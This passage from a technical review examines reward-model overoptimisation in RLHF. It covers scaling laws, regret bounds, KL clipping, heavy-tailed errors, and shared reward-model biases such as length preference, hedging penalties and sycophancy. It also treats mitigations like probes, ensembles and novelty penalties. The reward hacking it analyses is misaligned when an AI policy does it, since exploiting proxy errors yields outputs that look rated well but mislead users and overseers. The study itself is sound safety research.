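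More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons was better. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on.

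A policy of 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. A KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given KL but not the gold score, which made it equivalent to stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

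### Revisions since 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the measurements to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula again fitted well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. However, a parabola in $d$ fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula is not firmly established. Smaller models, and models with a small KL budget, extrapolated more strongly on simple features such as length.

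The 2022 formulas don't include the number of comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how their coefficients depend on it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and suppose that a fraction $p$ of the responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no policy can then gain more than

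$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and the best of $m$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 per cent. At 300,000 comparisons, a KL budget above 13.3 doesn't raise the bound further.

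In this theory the gain levels off instead of falling. Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which is the expected true reward given the comparisons. For any policy, the average of this proxy equals the average true reward, so it can't be overoptimised. The falling curves of 2022 must therefore come from differences between trained networks and this ideal proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on $M$, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a fit to $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in that score, compared with 99.0 per cent for $\log M$ and 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt M$. Returns clearly diminish as $M$ grows, but these data hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels,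 statistical tests favoured the predicted form. The experiments selected and reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so the law has yet to be tested with reinforcement learning or human judgements.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on short stories. Their reward models were judges, which are language models that read two stories and write which one is better. "Thinking" judges reason in text before giving a verdict, and are trained by reinforcement learning on whether the verdict matches the label. "Answer-only" judges are trained to output the verdict directly. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes.

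Thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds for online DPO, which applies DPO to fresh pairs of the policy's own responses. The answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The average difference was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning 67 per cent of comparisons on the usual scale. Within one thinking judge's training run, a version with 79.2 per cent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. These results count against the earlier hint that validation loss determines how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

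The study also complicates two other findings from 2022. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at 460. This needn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL instead of training steps. Weakening the regularisation in DPO fiftyfold raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so over that range the penalty mostly limited how much the policy improved.

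The gold judge is itself an answer-only model, so it may favour policies trained against other answer-only models. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger judge compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, too few to settle the matter. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

### Low average error, high regret

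Regret is the true reward that a policy loses by following the learned scores instead of the true ones. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), Fluri and co-authors proved that, for a given data distribution, regret is guaranteed to be low if the reward model's average error is low enough. But they also proved that for any fixed error level, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still allow large regret.

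The two statements are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best response to a prompt has a reward of 0.9. A response $z$ with a true reward of 0 makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data. The reward model gives $z$ a score of 1 and scores every other response correctly. Its average error on the data is 0.00001, but a policy that maximises the score always writes $z$, so its regret is 0.9.

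A stricter standard would solve the problem with this data, but not if $z$ were much rarer. If no response is rarer than $z$ is here, an average error below 0.000001 means that no score can be off by more than 0.1, so $z$ can't overtake the best response. In general, if the rarest response has share $p$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, every score is within $\varepsilon/p$ of the truth and regret is at most $2\varepsilon/p$. If $z$ were a hundred times rarer, the average error would fall to 0.0000001, which meets the stricter standard, but the regret would still be 0.9.

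For language, $p$ is tiny. A 100-token response in which each token has probability one half occurs about once in $10^{30}$ samples. The guarantee is therefore useless for individual responses. In practice, a network's errors tend to extend over many similar responses, as the kernel describes, so the relevant probability is that of the whole group.

A bound from *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* links the error to the distance the policy has moved. The difference between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward is at most

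$$C\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{D_\theta}{D_{\mathrm{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]},$$

where $L$ is the mean squared error on the reward model's training distribution, $D_{\mathrm{train}}$, and $D_\theta$ is the distribution of prompts and responses under the policy. For the policy that always writes $z$, when $z$ makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data, $\sqrt L$ is 0.0032 and $C$ is 316. Their product is 1, exactly the amount by which the reward model overrates $z$, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions.

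However, the bound quickly becomes uninformative as $n$ grows. If the training data come from the reference policy, best-of-$n$ has $C = n/\sqrt{2n-1}$. With a typical error of 0.1, the bound is 0.23 for $n = 10$ but 2.2 for $n = 1{,}000$, which is more than the range of rewards. Developers can try to reduce $C$ by reweighting the data, or reduce the overrating by using ensembles and penalising novelty.

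### What the KL penalty costs a rare response

Moving all the probability to $z$ requires a KL divergence of $\log 100{,}000 = 11.5$. If $z$ were ten times rarer, the KL would rise by only 2.3, but $z$'s contribution to the average error would shrink tenfold. A KL penalty discourages rare responses, but as a response gets rarer, the penalty grows much more slowly than the response's contribution to the test error shrinks. Fluri and co-authors likewise found that regularising the policy doesn't remove the mismatch between error and regret.

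The penalty in real training code can be even weaker. Developers estimate KL from the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities for each sampled response. A few extreme ratios can destabilise training, so developers often clip each log ratio to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. With $\tau = 5$, the log ratio for the response $z$ counts as 5 instead of 11.5, and the penalty would be no larger if $z$ were even rarer under the reference policy.

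*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* treats clipping as a separate source of error, next to the reward shift above and the sampling error that comes from using finitely many prompts and responses. For $n$ prompts with $k$ responses each, and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the sampling error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no greater than

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\right)(1+2\beta\tau)\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

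Tighter clipping reduces this error by narrowing the range of the penalty, but it also moves the clipped objective further from the intended one, and more data does not remove that difference. For a fixed number of samples, the bound is smaller with more prompts and fewer responses to each. With $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 10$ and 95 per cent confidence, it is 0.14 for four responses to each of 1,000 prompts and 0.09 for one response to each of 4,000. This bound applies to a policy chosen in advance. Training uses the samples to choose the policy, so a bound for the trained policy needs further terms.

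### Heavy and light tails

So far $z$ was overrated by a fixed amount. If rarer responses can be overrated by ever larger amounts, the outcome depends on how quickly such errors thin out. Write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ the error. If the two are independent and normal, both with mean zero, then, as Gao and colleagues show, responses with proxy reward $u$ have an average true reward of

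$$u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

With equal variances, half of any apparent gain is real. Optimisation then never lowers the true reward, so independent normal errors can't explain why the gold scores fell.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors with heavier tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward, there are policies that achieve it with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

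The construction raises the probability of a score above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and scales down the probabilities of all other scores. With $c = 10$, we can compare a heavy tail, where scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, with a light tail, where that probability is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Heavy tail: gain in average score | Heavy tail: KL | Light tail: gain in average score | Light tail: KL |
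|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 15 | 1.06 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires almost no change to the policy as the threshold rises. The policy in the last row changes one response in 100,000. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly moves, so almost all of the gain is error in the learned reward. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

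The KL-penalised objective has no optimum in this case because the constant $Z(x)$ in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite. Higuchi and colleagues avoid the same problem in their model by using a cutoff radius. The theorem shows that bad policies with low KL exist, but it does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and proxy reward would both grow without limit. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded.

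The light-tailed counterpart is reassuring. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the error has variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet a total score above 10 almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because that takes an error of 4.5 standard deviations, whereas quality alone would have to reach 10. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but either way stricter selection stops helping.)

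Direct evidence on real reward models is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 responses from a chat model. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrates. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

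This is mostly consistent with light tails, but the samples are too small to show what happens once in a million responses, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The measurements are also of the total score, so one can only infer the tail of the error from them. The experiments of Aouad and colleagues give indirect evidence of light tails in the true reward. The best of $m$ draws grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$ for a normal tail, like $\log m$ for an exponential tail and like a power of $m$ for a power-law tail. The first two forms fitted their gold scores far better than $\sqrt M$ did.

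If tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured must have another cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are dependent, because policies that produce high errors may activate features that make responses worse. The correctness-and-length model has this dependence, since its longest answers have the largest errors and extra length probably makes an answer worse beyond some point.

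### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Even a reward model without any ranking errors can be a poor one to train on. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training is slow if the scores of the responses the policy usually writes are too close together. For a policy with one adjustable logit per response, the gradient for response $y$ is

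$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. The length of the whole gradient can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores. A reward model that gives three likely answers the scores 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may have them in perfect order, but it produces almost no gradient.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the scores under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times as long. This bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy. In the simpler case of one logit per response, they also show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost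 entirely inaccurate one is fast, provided the inaccurate model singles out a response that happens to be good.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with reward models that had seen different proportions of the policy's own responses. Another, stronger reward model supplied the true reward. They also built a reward model that ranked responses perfectly by compressing the true scores without changing their order.

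| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

*Selected reward models from Razin and colleagues, with all scores normalised to the same scale.*

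Training on the compressed reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned proxies even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other responses, although these figures come from only six reward models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

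A reward model with high variance can still be overoptimised. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in proxy reward for every policy, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. A reward model can also separate the likely responses of one language model but not those of another. The best reward model therefore differed between policies, which a single ranking by benchmark accuracy can't capture.

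Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, but it also makes the KL penalty ten times weaker relative to the score, so the policy moves further towards whatever the reward model overrates. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids this trade-off because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

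## Errors that reward models share, and penalties for unfamiliar responses

Every reward model for human preferences makes errors, and what developers can do about them depends on whether other reward models make the same ones. If one training run happens to produce a model that overrates a certain phrase, a model from another run will probably disagree, which can warn developers of the error. Comparing the models gives no such warning if they all make the same error.

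### Biases in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five open reward models for biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, in which different language models were trained with the same procedure. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter model from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older, much weaker model built on DeBERTa. Most of the tests use questions with known answers, so the researchers could change one property of a response without changing whether it was correct.

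To test for length bias, they had a language model solve grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. For overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and measured how much less often the reward model ranked it above an incorrect one. For answer order, they moved the correct option through the four positions of a multiple-choice question.

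The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. The researchers then changed the user's message to suggest a wrong answer and counted how often the reward model gave the higher score to the response that agreed with the user.

Style is harder to change in isolation, so they measured a correlation instead. For each of 4,800 chat responses, they calculated how probable the text was under one language model compared with the median of nine others. A response that is relatively probable under Qwen2.5-7B, for example, resembles that model's own writing.

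| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, padded correct solution | Accuracy lost to hedging | Agreement with a wrong user | Spread across answer positions | Correlation with Qwen2.5-7B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 27.7 | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 17.2 | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 7.8 | 0.24 |
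| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 7.6 | 0.25 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 10.8 | 0.27 |

*Results from Fein and colleagues, in per cent or percentage points except for the last column. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across positions on GSM8K.*

All five reward models penalise hedging and tend to score text higher if its style resembles Qwen2.5-7B's. The style result is weaker evidence of an error, because the test did not control for answer quality, and better answers may tend to be in that style. The style correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute size across the ten language models.

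The direction of length bias depends on the model and the task. DeBERTa favours long answers, and when this bias is removed, its scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The four newer models lose 7.5 to 25 points of accuracy when the correct solution is padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this loss to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, although padding may also have made the solutions worse in other ways. On the mixed prompts of RewardBench2, however, scores rose with length for all five models, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61.

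### Removing a direction from the representation

To correct a bias, Fein and colleagues average the hidden representations of responses with the property, subtract the average for responses without it, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $p$, known as a probe. They then remove the component along $p$ from every representation $h$:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component entirely. If the score is $u\cdot h$, this is the same as replacing the head $u$ with $u - (u\cdot p)\,p$.

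In the correctness-and-length model, a single comparison produced the head (0.5, 0.5). A probe trained on pairs that differ only in length gives $p = (0,1)$, and the corrected head (0.5, 0) ranks a correct short answer above a wrong long one. If the long answers used for the probe were also more often correct, so that $p = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, the corrected head would be (0, 0), and the correction would remove the reward for correctness along with the length bias.

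| Reward model | Accuracy, padded correct solution | Accuracy lost to hedging | Win rate against the uncorrected model, best of 64 | GSM8K accuracy, best of 64 (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 46.6 | −3.6 | 54.4 | 32.8 → 36.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 75.9 | −1.5 | 51.8 | 65.8 → 65.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 81.4 | 1.8 | 51.7 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 69.8 | 0.8 | 51.5 | 68.3 → 68.5 |
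| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.5 | 0.5 | 46.2 | 71.5 → 71.3 |

*Results after correction, from Fein and colleagues, in per cent or percentage points. The last two columns use the length correction. The win rate is for AlpacaEval and adjusts for length.*

The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. It also made the remaining preference for plain answers more sensible by tying it to whether the model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one about 99 per cent of the time in either case. After the correction, it did so 65 per cent of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 34 per cent when it could not. The length correction worked well on three of the newer models, but the 2-point gain for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. Results for answer order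 were mixed, with the spread falling from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but staying the same for Skywork-Llama-8B.

The correction worked poorly on sycophancy. On the BigBench tasks, it lowered Skywork-Qwen-8B's agreement with wrong users from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions that the model got wrong by itself, it also lowered agreement with users who were right, from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. This resembles the second probe in the example. In a separate test, linear classifiers trained on the representations separated helpful from harmful agreement poorly, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For length and hedging, they scored between 0.81 and 1.

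On new data, the correction did little harm but brought only modest benefits. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of 5 points, which is generous, since the top five models on that leaderboard are within about 5 points of each other. The probe from mathematics problems reduced DeBERTa's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised the AllenAI model's from 0.37 to 0.44. The AllenAI model's correlation on these prompts was already positive, so the probe moved it further from zero, although Fein and colleagues see the change as undoing an overcorrection.

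For the test on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, they built new probes from other AlpacaEval prompts. The result therefore shows that a probe carries over to new prompts of the same kind, but the AllenAI model still got worse. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, almost entirely because of DeBERTa.

### Trading one bias for another

A policy trained on a corrected reward model may still exploit whatever bias remains. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a study with the same two lead authors, used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter policy on the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for each token. As the penalty rose from zero to its highest setting, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open questions, fell from 56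 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues set the penalty by hand instead of estimating the reward model's length bias, so a milder penalty might have done less damage.

A small calculation shows how a correction can have this effect. Suppose length and confidence are Gaussian under the reference policy, each with variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. If the reward is $w_1$ times length plus $w_2$ times confidence, the optimal policy raises average confidence by

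$$\frac{w_2 + \rho\, w_1}{\beta}.$$

Suppose $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = -0.5$, where $\rho$ is negative because hedging adds words. Confidence then rises by 0.25 before the correction and by 0.5 after the correction sets $w_1$ to zero, because the reward for length had been limiting the rise. Under another reference policy, with $\rho = 0.5$, the same correction reduces the rise from 0.75 to 0.5.

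The two cases have the same reward model and the same correction, so they get identical results on any fixed test set. Using a similar Gaussian model, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows every response's true reward. They recommend running best-of-$n$ or a short training run with the corrected model and measuring several properties of the resulting responses. None of the 30 published mitigation studies they surveyed reports enough of these measurements.

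### Shortcuts in the preference data

Biases can also come from the way researchers collected a dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, leaving out a different fifth of the users each time. For each comparison, 20 models had trained on it and five had not. The researchers measured memorisation as the difference between the average probabilities that these two groups assigned to the user's choice. They then trained a small network to predict these quantities from features of the responses and users.

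In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote each response. The reward models never received this information, but they could infer it from style. Their ranking of the 21 language models had a rank correlation of at least 0.81 with the users' ranking. They applied this ranking to unseen comparisons and memorised the cases in which a user preferred a response from a generally less popular language model.

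All the responses in the second dataset, Community Alignment, came from one language model, so the reward models could not use that shortcut. They still did much worse on unseen comparisons by users with at most a secondary education. Unlike the other users, nearly all of this group had joined in a second recruitment wave, and the reward models seem to have memorised something specific to that wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English or in the topics they discussed.

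For length and compliance, by contrast, the models usually got unseen comparisons right if the user had chosen the longer response or the one that complied with the request, but tended to fail if the user had chosen a brief answer or a refusal. They ranked these exceptions correctly only after training on them. The kernel account also suggests that models learn the general rule before the exceptions, because thousands of comparisons support the rule, while each exception needs its own pattern, with a much smaller eigenvalue.

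The models also memorised comparisons in which the user had a strong preference, although these should need memorising least. With PRISM, the training loss required a larger gap in score for these pairs, which probably contributed, but the effect also appeared with Community Alignment, where the loss had no such requirement.

These findings are correlational, and the training exaggerated memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, though accuracy on held-out comparisons peaked after one. Their main models had 1 billion parameters, and a smaller experiment on PRISM with 3-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Models trained for a single pass would learn fewer of the exceptions but would still learn the shortcuts, which any reward model trained on the same comparisons is likely to pick up.

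### What an ensemble can detect

An early method for reducing overoptimisation was to train an ensemble of reward models that differ only in their random seeds and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-$n$ sampling, up to $n = 12{,}500$, they observed no overoptimisation with the lowest score or the variance penalty. The plain mean did lead to overoptimisation when they flipped 25 per cent of the training labels. With PPO, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

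The experiments used a larger reward model as the true reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. This hides any error that the proxy reward model shares with the larger one. If both overrate long answers, for example, the proxy counts as accurate. The flipped labels are also random mistakes, so they don't represent a preference that all the annotators share.

In *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles performed better than single reward models, but that some forms of reward hacking persisted because all the models in an ensemble made similar errors.

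For example, three reward models might all overrate long answers by roughly the same amount, and the second might also overrate an odd phrase.

| Response | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, with the odd phrase | 0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

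Ranking the responses by their mean score puts the one with the odd phrase first. Ranking them by their lowest score eliminates that error but puts the long, incorrect answer first. Subtracting the variance from the mean doesn't help either, because the variance of the long answer's scores is less than 0.01.

More models would not change this. If each model's error is a shared part $b$ plus an independent part with variance $s^2$, the average of $m$ models has an expected squared error of

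$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}.$$

With $b = s = 1$, this is 2 for one model, 1.33 for three and still 1 for infinitely many. The disagreement between the models gives an estimate of $s^2$ but no information about $b$.

The size of $s$ depends on where the training runs diverge. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The kernel helps explain this. Changing the fine-tuning seed changes only the order of the data and the initial head, so the members start with the same hidden representations, and training on a comparison pushes the scores of unseen responses in nearly the same direction in all of them.

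Suppose each head in the correctness-and-length model starts with random weights that have a standard deviation of 0.01. After one training step on the original comparison, every member scores the wrong long answer about 0.5 above the correct short one. The standard deviation of this gap across members is about 0.02. Further training on that comparison won't increase this spread, because it never changes the trade-off between correctness and length.

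Reward models that are pretrained separately have different representations, and therefore different kernels, so training on the same comparisons can change their scores for an unseen response differently. But the members of such an ensemble still learn from the same text and the same annotators, so all of them can learn a bias in the comparisons.

Training several large networks takes a lot of compute, and pretraining each one separately takes even more. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear heads on one shared network and reached a true reward similar to that of three full models. The experiment showed that heads alone can provide useful disagreement when a gold reward model defines the true reward, as it again did here. The gold model's own biases never count as errors in that setting, so the result does not necessarily contradict the advice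 to diversify pretraining.

### Subtracting a novelty score

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and lower the score of responses that look unfamiliar. They adapted the idea from curiosity in reinforcement learning, where an agent earns a bonus in states that a predictor network handles badly. Their method, called caution, turns the bonus into a penalty:

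1. Freeze the reward model and take the hidden state from one of its layers, $T(x,y)$, as the target.
2. Sample responses from the policy and train a smaller network, $P(x,y)$, to reproduce the target on them. This requires prompts but no human labels.
3. For each new response, calculate the predictor's squared error, $a(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$.
4. Rescale the reward and the error to mean 0 and variance 1, and select the response with the highest value of $r(x,y) - \lambda\,a(x,y)$.

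The predictor has learned to reproduce the target only on typical responses. Its error is likely to be larger on unusual responses, which makes the penalty larger.

Yu and colleagues tested this on up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mostly with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, so the other two benchmarks test it on new tasks.

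| Selection by | GSM8K: best $n$ | GSM8K: $n = 512$ | MATH-500: best $n$ | MATH-500: $n = 512$ | BigBench-Hard: best $n$ | BigBench-Hard: $n = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Yu and colleagues.*

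On GSM8K, the accuracy of the reward model's choices falls by almost 8 points between the best $n$ and $n = 512$, while the accuracy of the combined score's choices falls by 1.5 points. Yu and colleagues say accuracy rises steadily with $n$ when caution is included, but these figures show a small decline. The combined score's peak accuracy is 3.3 points higher than the reward model's.

On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model. The penalty alone selects the response that the predictor reproduces most accurately, without judging its quality. Adding the reward model therefore made the results worse in these tests, and caution succeeded partly because that reward model was so poor.

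The penalty may improve results partly by filtering out badly formatted answers, which is useful but easier than recognising bad reasoning. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first out of 1,000 candidates, and adding the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution also didn't state its final answer in the required format, which typical responses follow.

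Accuracy depends heavily on what the predictor is trained to reproduce. Yu and colleagues also trained predictors to reproduce a randomly initialised network, as the original curiosity method does. With four-fifths of the weight on the penalty, accuracy at $n = 512$ was 81.0 per cent for the reward model's features and 74.9 per cent for the random ones. Larger predictors had half the reconstruction error of small ones but led to slightly lower accuracy, apparently because they reproduced the target well even on unusual responses.

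### The posterior variance behind both methods

Ensembles and novelty scores can both be seen as estimates of one quantity, the variance calculated earlier for the correctness-and-length model. With the same prior on the head's weights, and noisy numerical labels for responses with representations $h_1,\dots,h_n$, the variance that remains at a new response $z$ is

$$v(z) = \sigma^2\, h_z^\top\Big(\sigma^2 I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top\Big)^{-1} h_z,$$

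where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the posterior variance of a kernel model with $K(z,x) = h_z\cdot h_x$. It is small if the data cover the direction of $h_z$ well. With comparisons, the difference between two representations takes the place of each $h$.

An ensemble reproduces this variance exactly only when each member has an initial head drawn from the prior, its own random noise on the labels, and a penalty that pulls it back towards that initial head. Ordinary ensembles use the same labels for every member and similar initial heads, so their disagreement can be far smaller than $v(z)$, as it was in the correctness-and-length example.

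To analyse the novelty score, we can use a linear predictor that starts at zero and learns a randomly chosen linear function of $h$ from noiseless data. It gets the function right in every direction that the training responses span and predicts zero in all others. Its expected squared error at $z$ is the squared length of the part of $h_z$ outside that span, which is the limit of $v(z)$ as the noise goes to zero. This argument applies most directly to random targets, the version that performed worse in practice, so it explains why prediction error can indicate novelty but not why the reward model's own features work better. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-$n$ in a linear model, but under assumptions that they call "somewhat strong".

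The labels don't appear in $v(z)$, so even an exact calculation would miss a bias that all the annotators share. The novelty penalty also won't lower the scores of long answers if the policy often writes them. It can reject a good response merely because the response is unusual, whereas an ensemble might accept that response if its members agree about it.

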